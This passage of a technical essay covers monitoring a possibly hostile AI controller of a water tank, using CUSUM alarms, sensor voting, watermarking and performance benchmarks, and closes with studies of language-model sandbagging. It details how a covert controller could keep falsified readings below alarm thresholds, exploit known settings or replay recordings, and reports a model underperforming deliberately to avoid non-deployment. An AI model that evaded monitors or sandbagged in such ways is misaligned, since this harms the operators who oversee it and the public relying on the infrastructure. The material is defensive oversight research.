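By about 3:46, the only remaining way to prevent the blackout might have been to cut off at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron, and even that may have been too late. Nobody cut the demand, and at 4:06 another major line failed and set off the cascading blackout. The task force's modelling suggests that cutting demand before 3:41 would have saved that line. If the operators had treated AEP's first call as a reason to test their alarms, they would have had 74 minutes to act before 3:46.

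The outside evidence was flawed, which partly excuses the people who doubted it. AEP dismissed the data from its recorder as a "fluke" a minute after its second call. A tree-trimming crew saw a line touch a tree but reported the wrong line, and the operator could see power still flowing on the one they named. MISO had received signals that switches had opened, but its staff had to look up which line each switch belonged to, and they missed the signals. Inspectors who flew over the lines that spring had reported fewer overgrown trees than in earlier years.

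*August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by NERC, which sets reliability rules for the North American grid, attributed the blackout to what people and organisations decided, did and failed to do. It rejected explanations such as "the alarm processor failed". On that view, more sensors at FirstEnergy would have achieved little unless staff also had a clear duty to act on the readings.

### A rule for acting on outside reports

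FirstEnergy's operators judged each caller by their own alarm system, which was the very thing that the calls put in doubt. A written rule can stop staff from making that mistake. At the town's tank, it might work like this:

1. When any outside report conflicts with the screen, the person on duty writes down both values and the time.
2. Within 15 minutes, someone checks the level through a path that the controller cannot alter, such as the float's display or a worker at the tank.
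3. If the check confirms the conflict, staff stop relying on every reading that passes through the same equipment as the false one, and they tell the manager who can order a switchover.
4. If nobody can finish the check in 15 minutes, they treat the report as confirmed.

The last step matters because a controller could otherwise avoid timely detection by slowing the checks. The rule will sometimes be wrong, so it alerts a manager instead of directly triggering a switchover, which has its own drawbacks.

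The rule works even if the caller is wrong about the cause. The tree-trimming crew named the wrong line, but a check of every line in that area would still have found the failed one. Staff should also keep reports that a check did not explain. One complaint about low pressure may come from a blocked kitchen pipe, but five from different streets on the same morning are harder to dismiss.

The alarm system needs its own check. The task force notes that operators can set up an alarm system to warn them when it fails, but FirstEnergy's had no such warning. If the controller is an AI, the test should start somewhere it cannot reach. A timer at the pump station could send a false high-level signal at irregular times. If staff did not hear the alarm, they would know that something along the signal's path had stopped it.

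### Voting and shared causes

A site with several independent channels can require two of them to agree before it raises an alarm. Suppose the tank has three: the float, a power-draw sensor on the pump and a pressure recorder in the town. Each raises a false alarm on 1 percent of days. If the false alarms are independent, the chance that at least two occur on the same day is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

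or about once in nine years.

But the channels may also fail together. A thunderstorm can disturb the pump's power, jolt the float and upset the pressure recorder. Suppose that 5 percent of each channel's false alarms come from causes that set off all three. Then all three raise a false alarm together on 0.05 percent of days, and each raises one by itself on the other 0.95 percent. The chance of at least two on one day becomes

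0.0005 + 3 × 0.0095² × 0.9905 + 0.0095³ ≈ 0.0008,

or about once in three and a half years. Almost two-thirds of those alarms come from the shared causes.

| Alarms needed | Time between false alarms, all independent | Time between false alarms, 5% shared |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 34 days | 35 days |
| Two of three | 9 years | 3½ years |
| All three | 2,700 years | 5½ years |

Requiring all three sensors to agree looks far better in the middle column but only slightly better in the last. An engineer who wants even fewer false alarms should look for causes the sensors share, such as a common power supply or a technician who calibrates all three with the same faulty instrument.

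Voting also affects how often the site catches real trouble. If each channel detects a draining tank 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, at least two will detect it about 97 percent of the time, but all three only 73 percent. If the controller can silence the pressure recorder, a two-out-of-three vote needs both remaining channels to detect the problem, which happens 81 percent of the time. If it can silence two channels, the vote never raises an alarm, even when the third channel detects the problem.

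Voting therefore works much better against random faults than against a controller that can reach several channels. To guard against such a controller, the town can send someone to look at the tank whenever any one channel raises an alarm, and require two channels to agree before it takes more disruptive steps. Any one of the three will raise a false alarm about once a month, so the visits are cheap, and they give the town a chance to find out that the outvoted channel was right.

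## Setting alarms for small, persistent deviations

Before a channel can be used in a vote, someone has to decide how far its reading must stray from normal to count as an alarm. That threshold is easy to set when a tank empties in an afternoon. But a covertly hostile controller is more likely to keep each deviation small and continue for weeks, so the alarm has to add up evidence that means little in any one minute.

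### Judging one residual or adding them up

At the town's tank, a monitoring computer that the controller cannot write to could compare the reported rise in level with the rise implied by the flow meters every minute and record the difference, called the residual. Suppose the controller cannot alter the flow meters, but they are slightly noisy, so the residual scatters around zero with a standard deviation (a measure of its usual size) of 1 millimetre. The controller then starts adding 1 millimetre a minute to the level reading, so the tank drains while the screen looks normal. This shifts the average residual by one standard deviation.

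The simplest test checks each residual separately and raises an alarm if it exceeds a limit. If the noise is normally distributed, a limit of 4.62 millimetres gives about one false alarm a year. But a shift of 1 millimetre rarely lifts a residual that high. The alarm takes almost five days on average, and by then the tank has been empty for nearly two days.

A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, keeps a running total:

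S₀ = 0, and Sₖ = max(0, Sₖ₋₁ + d·xₖ − d²/2).

Here xₖ is the latest residual in standard deviations, and d is the shift the test is designed to detect. The amount added each minute, d·xₖ − d²/2, is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, and it is positive when the residual is more likely after the shift than before it. The total tends to fall during normal running and to rise after a shift. It can't go below zero, so months of good behaviour don't leave a large negative total that would delay the alarm when an attack begins. The alarm sounds when the total reaches a threshold h.

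With d = 1, six minutes might look like this:

| Minute | Residual (mm) | Amount added | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.8 | −1.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.6 |

No residual comes near 4.62, but the total has begun to climb. When the shift is known and the readings are independent, no other test with the same limit on false alarms has a shorter worst-case average delay than CUSUM.

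A single-residual test is still useful for sudden jumps. If the controller added 6 millimetres to every reading, that test would usually raise an alarm in the first minute, while this CUSUM would need two or three minutes.

### How long an alarm takes

The threshold h sets both the false-alarm rate and the delay. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, give the formulas for a signal that the test measures continuously. With I = d²/2,

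mean time between false alarms = (eʰ − h − 1) / I

mean detection delay = (h − 1 + e⁻ʰ) / I.

The quantity I is the average amount the total grows per reading after the shift begins. For separate readings, such as one a minute, the formulas are approximations. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, proves that they become exact as the shift shrinks towards zero, under conditions that bell-curve noise meets.

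A year has 525,600 minutes. For a shift of 0.1 standard deviations, I is 0.005, so one false alarm a year requires eʰ − h − 1 = 525,600 × 0.005 = 2,628. That gives h ≈ 7.88 and a delay of 6.88 / 0.005 ≈ 1,376 minutes, or about 23 hours. The same steps give the other rows:

| Shift (standard deviations) | I | Threshold h | CUSUM delay | Single-residual delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 12.48 | 23 minutes | 5 days |
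| 0.1 | 0.005 | 7.88 | 23 hours | 7 months |
| 0.01 | 0.00005 | 3.42 | 34 days | 11 months |

The last two figures for the single-residual test are close to the year it would take to raise a false alarm, so they hardly count as detection.

For a fixed shift, reducing false alarms adds little to the detection delay. If the controller shifts the readings by 0.1 standard deviations, allowing one false alarm every ten years instead of one a year lengthens the delay from 23 hours to about 31. The size of the shift matters far more. With one false alarm a year and a 24-hour fallback window, a shift of 0.1 standard deviations leaves the operators about an hour to decide and switch. With a shift of 0.01, the alarm comes a month after the window closes.

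### Correlated readings and unknown shifts

The table assumes that each reading's error is independent of the one before. Real errors often persist, because a flow meter that reads slightly high now will probably still read high a minute later. Polunchenko and Raghavan (2017), in *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure*, describe such readings with the model

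Xₙ = μ + λXₙ₋₁ + εₙ,

where λ is the share of each deviation that carries over to the next reading and ε is fresh noise. They point to many earlier studies in which tests designed for independent data gave seriously misleading results on data like this.

If λ is 0.9, the CUSUM for a 0.1 shift will raise a false alarm roughly every six hours instead of once a year. The engineer can fix this by subtracting 0.9 times the previous residual from each new one, which leaves only the fresh noise but also cancels most of a lasting shift. Each reading then carries (1 − λ)/(1 + λ), or one nineteenth, of the information that an independent reading would, and the 23-hour delay becomes about ten and a half days. Reading the meters every second would not help much, since neighbouring errors would be almost identical. Polunchenko and Raghavan also found that λ can change along with the shift, and that one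 particular new value makes the change hardest to detect.

An operator usually doesn't know in advance how large the shift will be. A CUSUM designed for a large shift works badly on a small one, because the total keeps falling if the real shift is less than half of d. Running three tests side by side avoids this. If each may raise one false alarm in three years, together they raise about one a year:

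| Real shift | Delay if the test is designed for it | Delay if the test is designed for a shift of 1 | Delay with three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 minutes | 23 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 0.1 | 23 hours | 47 days | 27 hours |
| 0.01 | 34 days | 10 months | 48 days |

*Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) describes another test, which estimates the unknown shift from the most recent readings and uses that estimate to detect the change. Its detection delay approaches the best possible as false alarms become rare. But the test requires an exact statistical model of normal readings, and it assumes a known minimum size for the shift, which a hostile controller can stay below.

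Learning what is normal takes time as well. The average of 10,000 independent readings, about a week's worth, is typically wrong by 0.01 standard deviations. In a test for shifts of that size, this error would cause a false alarm or hide a real attack. Cutting the error to 0.002 takes 250,000 readings, or almost six months, during which the operator has to be confident that nobody is tampering.

Delays also grow with the number of sites. *Robustness of the N-CUSUM stopping rule in a Wiener disorder problem* (2014) analyses N tests running side by side, where the shift has the same known size in all of them. When false alarms are rare, the delay exceeds the best possible one by at most (2/d²) × ln N readings. For a company with 400 tanks that accepts one false alarm a year in total, the delay at a shift of 0.1 is up to 43 hours instead of 23.

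### A controller that chooses the shift

If the harm a controller causes is proportional to both the size of the shift it introduces and how long the shift lasts, a larger shift does more harm each day but triggers an alarm sooner. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley worked out the best choice for an adversary that knows only the average time between false alarms, γ. The damage before the alarm is greatest when the shift is on the order of 1/√γ.

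At the tank, the damage is the gap between the reported level and the real one. The formulas give these averages for one false alarm a year, even when the operator has a CUSUM designed for exactly the shift that the controller chose:

| False addition per minute | Average delay | Hidden gap at the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 mm | 23 minutes | 2 cm |
| 0.1 mm | 23 hours | 14 cm |
| 0.01 mm | 34 days | 49 cm |
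| 0.0046 mm | 85 days | 56 cm |
| 0.001 mm | 8 months | 34 cm |

Patience helps up to a point. The worst case, 56 centimetres, equals almost an hour of the town's average water use. That matters little on an ordinary day but could matter during a large fire.

The operator can shrink this gap by accepting more false alarms, but only slowly, because the greatest damage grows with the square root of γ, the average time between false alarms. Accepting one false alarm a month instead of one a year cuts the worst case from 56 to 16 centimetres, and halving it again would take about one a week. If the adversary's shift shrinks in proportion to 1/√γ, the detection delay grows in proportion to γ. When the shift is exactly 1/√γ, the delay is about 56 percent of γ, so a real alarm comes not much sooner than a false one. The 2026 paper extends the result to an adversary that changes the spread of the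 readings as well as their average. With one false alarm a year, an increase in variance of around a tenth of a percent would stay hidden in the same sense.

### Why a detection rate says little

Researchers usually test a detector by launching a set of attacks and counting how many it catches. Urbina and colleagues first did this at their small water treatment plant, where a CUSUM caught every attack they tried. They then considered an attacker who knows the model, the test and its threshold. Such an attacker designs a new attack for each threshold, always staying just below it, so the same detector's detection rate drops to zero by definition.

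They instead measure the largest deviation per minute that an undetected attack can cause and the expected time between false alarms. They prefer this time to a percentage because a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent means about one false alarm a day for a test that runs every minute, but 86 a day for one that runs every second. A better detector allows a smaller deviation for the same time between false alarms.

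Their CUSUM needs no assumption about the size of the shift. It adds up the absolute residuals |r| minus an allowance δ:

Sₖ₊₁ = max(0, Sₖ + |rₖ| − δ).

An adaptive attacker facing a single-residual test with a limit of 10 millimetres could falsify a level by 10 millimetres every minute, or 60 centimetres in an hour. If the CUSUM has an allowance of 2 millimetres and a threshold of 20, the attacker can falsify the level by 22 millimetres in the first minute but only 2 in each later one, or 14 centimetres in an hour.

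Urbina and colleagues tried adaptive attacks in four settings:

| Setting | Undetected attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Acidity at the test plant | 10, averaging 4 minutes | The water became dangerously acidic in under 3 minutes with two process models and in over 5 with the best |
| Water level at the test plant | 20, averaging 40 minutes | CUSUM could prevent a spill at one false alarm every 170 minutes; a single-residual test could do so only with very frequent false alarms |
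| Recordings from a large US water utility | 10 minutes each | CUSUM again allowed smaller deviations |
| Simulated grid frequency | Starting after 50 seconds | CUSUM did better except at settings with constant false alarms |

In the acidity test, the plant normally kept the water's pH near 7, and a pH below 5 would have damaged its filters and pipes. The attacker made the water look less acidic than it was, so the acid pump kept running. With the best process model, a nonlinear one fitted to the plant's data, a CUSUM threshold of 0.05 kept the pH above 5 throughout a four-minute attack. No model could prevent the damage if the attacker had enough time. The comparison also covered only settings that produced a false alarm every couple of minutes, which no control room would tolerate.

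The water-level test is closer to the town's tank. The inlet valve was supposed to close at 0.8 metres, and the tank overflowed at 1.1. Starting at 0.5 metres, the attacker reported a level that rose more slowly than the real one. To make the tank overflow, the attacker needed a gap of 0.3 metres between the real and reported levels by the time the reported level reached 0.8. The CUSUM used an allowance of 0.002 for readings taken every second.

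One false alarm every 170 minutes is still more than eight a day. A company with 400 tanks would get about 3,400 a day, far too many for its crews to check. The figure also comes from only eight hours of normal running, long enough to expect about three false alarms, so the true rate could easily be quite different.

The researchers collected network traffic at the utility from a system with more than 100 control devices. A model that used two closely related signals limited the damage better than a model of either signal alone. This result assumes that the attacker could change only one of the signals, but an AI controller may be able to change both.

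### Why manipulating equipment is harder to hide

Urbina and colleagues concluded that attacks on equipment such as pumps and generators are harder to hide than attacks on sensors. An attacker who falsifies a sensor chooses the exact number that the detector receives, but one who manipulates equipment has to predict how the process will respond, which also depends on things outside the attacker's control, such as customers turning on their heaters. Their evidence comes from the grid simulation, because hiding such an attack at the plant would have meant switching the pumps on and off so rapidly that they broke.

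The grid's own control rules also limited the damage. With one common rule, which reacts only to the current error in frequency, the attacker could hold the frequency away from its target. When the rule also reacted to the accumulated error, the correction kept growing until the frequency returned to normal. The attack could still briefly cause a large error, and a sudden deviation of more than 0.5 hertz can damage generators beyond repair.

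This protection requires a trustworthy controller to make the correction. A hostile AI controller will not correct its own sabotage, so the benefit remains only where a separate local device controls the equipment. The finding is most useful when an independent sensor monitors the equipment, because the AI controller then has to guess what that sensor will show.

### Longer attacks and attacks that raise alarms

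The experiments with adaptive attackers lasted minutes, far less than the months a controller has. In *Optimization-based attack against control systems with CUSUM-based anomaly detection*, Gualandi, Maggio and Papadopoulos simulated a weight on a spring whose controller received false position readings. They searched for the attack that moved the weight furthest without setting off a CUSUM alarm. Longer attacks did more damage, up to the longest they tried, 27.5 seconds. The most effective attacks pushed at the spring's natural frequency, so that small pushes added up as they do on a swing.

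An older attack, in which the false signal grows exponentially, was considered among the most damaging. It was as effective as the new attacks for up to 3 seconds, but much less effective after that. A detector that passes a test with short or standard attacks may therefore do much worse against a long one. The simulation had no noise and its CUSUM had no allowance, so the effect sizes would differ at a real plant.

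One of the attacks that passed the CUSUM made a few large jumps, and a single-residual test with a suitable limit would have caught it after 2.3 seconds. A gentler version passed both tests. Running the two tests together adds little overhead and would catch at least the first attack.

A later study by Gualandi and Papadopoulos, *Worst-Case Impact Assessment of Multi-Alarm Stealth Attacks Against Control Systems*, measured how much of the damage a CUSUM prevented on a similar spring. To prevent 90 percent, it had to raise a false alarm at least every 3 seconds or so. Operators can't investigate that many alarms, so the researchers added a second detector that counts them. The expected number in 330 readings was 11, and the second detector accepted between 10 and 12.

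The count also catches an attack that avoids every alarm, because raising no alarms is suspicious. But an attacker who knows about the count can raise a normal number of alarms, and doing so let the attack push the weight to 15.45 units instead of 14.4.

The same check could work at the tank. If false alarms usually come at random about once a month, the chance of six months without any is only about 1 in 400. Such a gap might mean that someone had replaced the noisy readings with smoother false ones, or simply that a technician had raised the threshold and forgotten to write it down.

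### Warning before an attack is detectable

Since some attacks will stay below any threshold, an operator can also ask how much harm an undetected attack could do from the plant's current state. Azzam and colleagues built an early-warning method on this question. It warns when an attack could succeed, whether or not one is under way.

The engineer first calculates how far the true condition of the process could differ from the estimated one while the detector's alarm rate stayed normal. This gives a region of possible conditions around the estimate. During operation, software predicts the estimate several steps ahead, places the region around each prediction, and looks for the first step l at which part of the region is unsafe. The suspicion score is

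(share of the region that is unsafe) / (1 + l).

If a tenth of the region is unsafe four steps ahead, the score is 0.1/5 = 0.02. If the same share is unsafe one step ahead, the score is 0.1/2 = 0.05. Azzam and colleagues suggest two warning levels, based on how long people need to act. An early warning might prompt staff to save logs and collect more data, and a later one might prompt them to move the process away from danger.

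Suppose the town's tank must always hold at least 2 metres of water. A hidden gap averages 56 centimetres in the worst case but will sometimes be larger, so staff allow 1 metre. A crew needs 45 minutes to arrive, during which the level can fall by 45 centimetres with the pump off. Staff should therefore get a warning when the displayed level falls to about 3.45 metres, even if no test has raised an alarm.

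In simulations of a chemical process by Azzam and colleagues, warnings came well before a hidden attack could cause damage. The method needs a good linear model of the process and assumes that the estimate was correct when the attack began. A plant that always runs close to its limits would also be under warning most of the time, which is inconvenient but shows that the alarms alone can't protect it.

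### Detectors that learn what is normal

Building a process model by hand takes expert time, so many detectors learn one from recorded data. Urbina and colleagues tested several learned models. In their grid simulation, models that used both commands and readings limited hidden damage about ten times better than models that extrapolated from past readings alone. Azzam and colleagues note that some detectors that learn from data might catch the slow attack in their reactor example, but that detectors without a model of the physics still miss certain attacks.

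A learned detector treats whatever was in its training data as normal. If the controller was already keeping the tank low when the recording began, low levels will not raise an alarm. Retraining the detector from scratch on each week's readings causes a similar problem, because a shift of 0.01 standard deviations takes 34 days to detect, and long before then the detector will have learned to treat it as normal. Operators can avoid this by keeping an old, trusted set of readings and checking every new version of the detector against them.

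Published scores for learned detectors should be read with caution. Researchers often use recordings from Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), the same test plant where Urbina and colleagues ran their experiments. The attacks in a recording are fixed, so they can't adapt to the detector under test. A high score on them is a detection rate, with the weaknesses already described. Urbina and colleagues rate data from working plants as the best guide to false alarms but the worst for measuring damage, since nobody may attack a working plant. Simulations are best for measuring damage and worst for false alarms, and a test plant is partly suitable for both.

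The scoring rule can mislead as well. Under a common rule called point adjustment, a detector that flags a single moment of an attack gets credit for every moment of it. Suppose a recording lasts 10,000 minutes and contains two attacks of 600 minutes each, and a "detector" flags 0.5 percent of minutes completely at random. It has a 95 percent chance of hitting each attack at least once. On average:

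| | Without point adjustment | With point adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Attack minutes credited, of 1,200 | 6 | 1,141 |
| Normal minutes wrongly flagged | 44 | 44 |
| Share of attack minutes caught | 0.5% | 95% |
| Share of credited and false flags that are correct | 12% | 96% |

Under this rule, a random number generator therefore looks like an excellent detector. The rule also counts a flag in the last minute of an attack the same as one in the first minute, although only the earlier flag may leave time to switch. An operator comparing products should ask how long each took to raise its first alarm, how many false alarms it raised per week, and how much damage an attack designed against it could do.

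### If the controller can read the settings

So far, the controller at the tank has been adding a false amount on top of ordinary noise, and the noise sometimes pushes the running total over the threshold. A controller that writes the level reading and can also read the test's settings can avoid that risk by calculating the running total and choosing each false reading to keep it below the threshold.

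In the CUSUM for a shift of 1 standard deviation, a residual of exactly 0.5 adds 1 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 to the total. The controller can therefore add half a millimetre every minute without ever raising an alarm. The gap grows by 72 centimetres a day, so a tank that started at 4 metres is empty in less than six days. If the residuals had the same average shift but also contained ordinary noise, the CUSUM would raise an alarm after about two and a half hours.

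A second test that checks whether the readings vary as much as they should can easily catch residuals of exactly 0.5. A more careful controller would add realistic variation and still keep the total below the threshold. The test settings and running totals should therefore be stored on a computer that the controller can't read or write to.

Keeping the alarm settings secret gives limited protection, because the controller may be able to work them out. If it can read the maintenance log, it will know how often crews have gone out to false alarms, and the adversary in the 2025 paper needed only the average time between false alarms. Hiding a sensor's readings protects better than hiding the threshold, since a controller that can't see the readings can't calculate the total.

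The slower tests also limit a controller that knows everything. If the operator runs all three CUSUMs together, the one designed for a shift of 0.01 limits the hidden gap to about 44 centimetres, plus 7 millimetres a day after that. The controller can reach that limit without setting off any of the three, but a worker who measures the water level by hand once a month would find a gap that size on the first visit.

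## Testing the controller with probes and comparisons

A monthly hand measurement can expose a false water level, but it can't show that the controller is running the pump badly. Suppose the controller of the town's tank picks pumping times and speeds that use 2 percent more electricity than necessary, but reports every reading truthfully. The reported level and flows are consistent, so the residuals stay near zero and the passive alarms don't sound. To find withheld effort, operators have to compare the controller's performance with a benchmark for how well the job could be done.

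### Holding back in a test and in operation

A controller that deliberately underperforms in a test can influence a decision about itself, such as whether to let it handle the telemetry. The test may last only a few hours, and a controller that recognises the test can behave differently the rest of the time.

A controller that withholds effort in operation does harm directly, because the town pays for wasted electricity or enters a dry week with less water than it could have had. The controller has to withhold effort for a long time to do much damage, so operators get months of data. They also don't have to disguise a test, since they are measuring ordinary work.

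Either way, the shortfall is hard to detect because, as *Propensities Please* (2026) points out, the system's true ability may be unknown.

### Finding out what a good controller could achieve

A site that kept its old control program can run it in parallel with the AI. The old program receives the same readings and calculates its own commands, but these go only into a log, not to the pump. An engineer therefore has to use a model of the pump to estimate how much electricity they would have used. The readings should reach the old program through a path that the AI cannot alter. Otherwise the AI could feed it false readings to make it look worse.

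Another method is to alternate the two controllers and measure the energy each one uses instead of estimating it. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes two such trials by DeepMind, Google and the building-control company Trane. An AI and Trane's conventional rules ran the cooling plant on alternate days for three months. The researchers discarded the two hours after each handover, so that one controller's effects would not count in the other's results, and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. The AI used 9 percent less energy at a university and 13 percent less at a commercial building.

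A hostile controller could work at full ability during a three-month trial and hold back afterward. To prevent this, the company could keep using conventional control on a few randomly chosen days for as long as the AI is in service.

The comparison also has to cover every outcome that matters. *Optimal Control of District Cooling Energy Plant with Reinforcement Learning and MPC* (2023) compares three controllers on the same simulated week. A learned controller cut energy costs by 16.8 percent compared with a conventional baseline, and a controller that planned ahead using a model of the plant saved about as much. But the baseline matched the required cooling most closely, because its designers prioritized that. At the tank, comparing electricity alone would not reveal a controller that saved money by keeping the water dangerously low.

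Engineers can also replay past cases to a copy of the controller. They might give it the readings from the morning a water main burst and compare its commands with what they now know about which pumps should have started. But recorded readings don't respond to the copy's commands. The copy could notice this within minutes, and after its first few decisions the recording no longer matches what would have happened. A simulator does respond, but it may look artificial in other ways.

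Luo and colleagues used a simpler test with a known answer. They used their AI's model to predict how energy use would change if a chiller's target temperature moved by half a degree, then compared the prediction with the change they expected. They did this because earlier models often failed to account for the effects of their own commands.

A second AI can set a higher standard than the old program. It should come from a different developer and learn from different data, because two copies of one model might hold back in the same way and produce matching results. If the second AI finds a schedule that uses 5 percent less electricity, engineers can try it on the real pump. Failure to find a better schedule is only mildly reassuring, because the second AI may be a weaker system.

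None of these comparisons gives an upper limit on performance, but physics sometimes does. Lifting the town's hourly 300 cubic metres of water by 50 metres takes at least

300,000 kg × 9.81 m/s² × 50 m ≈ 147 million joules,

or about 41 kilowatt-hours. If engineers measure the pump and motor as 80 percent efficient at their best, the minimum is about 51. A controller that uses 52 can't be wasting more than about 2 percent. One that uses 60 could be wasting as much as 15 percent, although friction in the pipe may account for much of that.

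### How many days a 2 percent shortfall takes to establish

Suppose the town runs the old program in parallel and records each day how much more electricity the AI used than the program would have. The excess averages 2 percent, with a daily standard deviation of 5 percentage points because demand changes and the pump model is imperfect.

The town wants no more than a 1 percent chance of finding a shortfall that isn't there, and a 90 percent chance of finding a real one. If the daily figures are independent and follow a bell curve, the number of days it needs is

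n = ((2.33 + 1.28) × s / d)²,

where s is the daily standard deviation and d is the shortfall. The numbers 2.33 and 1.28 are the bell-curve values for 1 percent and 10 percent. With s = 5 and d = 2, n is 82 days. Other values give:

| Daily standard deviation | 5% shortfall | 2% shortfall | 1% shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 3 days | 14 days | 53 days |
| 5 points | 14 days | 82 days | 11 months |
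| 10 points | 53 days | 11 months | 3½ years |
| 15 points | 4 months | 2 years | 8 years |

The bottom row may be realistic for some sites. *A Relearning Approach to Reinforcement Learning for Control of Smart Buildings* (2020) reports an average weekly saving of 12.61 percent over 31 weeks. It gives 5.73 percent in brackets, which is apparently the spread between weeks. If so, and if the days were independent, the daily standard deviation would be about 15 percentage points.

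If half of each day's error carries over to the next, the test takes 245 days instead of 82. Alternating between the controllers also takes longer than running them in parallel, because each day measures only one of them. If daily electricity use varies by 5 percent around the level predicted from weather and demand, alternating takes 326 days to establish the same 2 percent difference. A three-month trial would easily confirm a 9 percent difference but would detect a 2 percent difference only about a third of the time.

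Staff also have to wait until the planned day to judge the result. If they check every evening and stop as soon as the average seems bad, the chance of a false finding will be well above 1 percent. A running test such as CUSUM avoids this problem because its threshold allows for constant checking.

### Why a shortfall does not show sabotage

After 82 days the town can be fairly confident that the AI used more electricity than the estimate for the old program. But the estimate may be wrong. If the pump model dates from when the pump was new, the estimate will be lower than any controller can now achieve.

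Luo and colleagues encountered several innocent causes of this kind. Chillers lose efficiency over months or years as scale, dirt and corrosion build up, then recover as soon as someone cleans them. Temperature sensors drift, and their readings jump after recalibration. Engineers also made several changes during the trials to the software that carried out the AI's commands.

Switching the pump to the old program for a while can rule out some of these explanations. If electricity use doesn't fall, the problem is in the pump or the estimate. If it does fall, the AI is doing worse than the old program, but that may be because it learned from poor data or because someone told it to keep more water in reserve. Luo and colleagues' initial historical data contained so few different commands that their models could not learn what other commands would do. A controller trained on such data could perform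 badly without being hostile.

Suppose one in five harmless controllers falls short by 2 percent or more. Even if every hostile controller did too, a shortfall that large would be only five times as likely from a hostile controller as from a harmless one. An operator who had put the chance of hostility at 1 in 10,000 should raise it to about 1 in 2,000, which may justify a closer look but hardly justifies switching to the fallback.

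The opposite result proves little too. An AI that beats the old program by 9 percent might be capable of 12.

### Adding a secret signal to the commands

Operators can also test whether the readings are live or replayed from a recording. *Physical Watermarking for Replay Attack Detection in Continuous-time Systems* (2021) explains that an ordinary residual test may be useless against a replay because the recorded residuals have the same statistics as real ones. The main exception is a system whose estimates drift apart under a long replay, which makes the replay detectable.

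The control engineers Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed a remedy called physical watermarking. A device adds a small random change to each command, so that the equipment receives

u = u* + Δu,

where u* is the original command and Δu is the watermark. The change affects the process, so it should reappear in the sensor readings. Old readings contain the effects of old changes, which don't match the new ones.

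At the tank, a device could randomly raise or lower the pump's flow by 30 cubic metres an hour, choosing again each minute. Each change moves the level by 1 millimetre, about as much as it varies anyway, so one minute is too short to tell live readings from replayed ones. A monitor therefore takes the unexplained part of each minute's rise, reverses its sign if the device had lowered the flow, and averages the results over an hour. The average is near 1 millimetre for live readings and near zero for replayed ones. If the monitor raised an alarm whenever the average fell below 0.5 millimetres, it would give a false alarm about once in two years and catch more than 99 percent of hour-long replays.

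A separate device between the controller and the pump has to add the random changes that make up the signal, and it should share the random numbers only with the independent monitor. If the AI chose the changes itself, it could calculate their effects and write them into its false readings.

Even this doesn't stop a controller that can see the true level, because it can add an error that grows by a millimetre a minute to the true readings and leave the watermark unchanged. But the watermark makes stored recordings useless, so the controller has to build its false readings from current ones. Alarms for small, persistent deviations might then catch the difference.

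Watermarking makes control worse. Engineers often measure the loss with the LQG cost, a weighted sum of squared deviations from target and squared control effort. In *Information Flow for Security in Control Systems* (2016), both this cost and the minimum evidence that a replay leaves rise in proportion to the watermark's variance. The paper's numerical example uses a watermark that raises the cost by 40 percent. *An On-line Design of Physical Watermarks* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2018) gives a method for finding the best trade-off between control and detection, even when engineers don't initially know the plant's parameters.

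If the pump's power rises with the cube of its flow, as it does when pipe friction dominates, varying the flow by 10 percent up and down uses 3 percent more electricity. That is more than the shortfall the town was trying to find, so the parallel program's estimate has to include the watermark. Halving the changes cuts the extra electricity to 0.75 percent but lengthens the test from one hour to about four. A water tank can easily tolerate these changes in flow, but Azzam and colleagues warn that the loss of control quality may be unacceptable in safety-critical systems.

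Staff can also change the process in ways the controller cannot predict. Suppose the town has two supply pipes to the tank, one longer than the other. A technician could switch between them with a hand valve at random times and leave no record on the control network. Pushing the same flow through the longer pipe takes more pressure at the pump, so a controller that forges pressure readings for the shorter pipe will report values that are too low when the longer one is in use. An honest controller may perform a little worse until it adapts, so staff should ignore a brief dip in performance and check whether the readings fit the pipe in use. Azzam and colleagues note that changing a plant's structure, for example by adding sensors, can remove the weaknesses that hidden attacks rely on but is often difficult and expensive, so this test is practical here only because the town already has a second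 pipe.

### Sandbagging in language models

Nobody appears to have published a test for sandbagging in an AI that controls a physical process. The experiments so far use language models, mostly on questions with known answers.

In an early study from 2024, van der Weij and colleagues told models to answer wrongly whenever a correct answer might reveal dangerous information. According to *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), the models gave wrong answers to questions they answered correctly under other instructions. This showed that they could underperform selectively when ordered to. *Lessons from a Chimp* also describes a study in which a model had the goal of advancing mathematics and learned that a score above 50 percent would prevent its deployment. The model did worse than it did without that warning, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform.

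*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes the hardest test of detection so far, a game run mainly by AISI. A red team prepared five models. Two were sandbaggers, which performed badly unless a hidden trigger appeared in their input. The trigger let the red team prove that these models still had the ability. The other three were harmless, but two of those had odd habits meant to confuse investigators. A blue team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers without training the models, then 80 more with training allowed.

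| Model | What it was | Verdict without training | Verdict with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger that imitated a smaller model on many tasks | Missed | Caught |
| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking tasks only | Caught | Missed |
| Baobab | Harmless, overused double negatives | Wrongly flagged | Wrongly flagged |
| Maple | Harmless, sometimes switched languages | Wrongly flagged | Cleared |
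| Yew | Harmless small model, padded to look larger | Wrongly flagged | Wrongly flagged |

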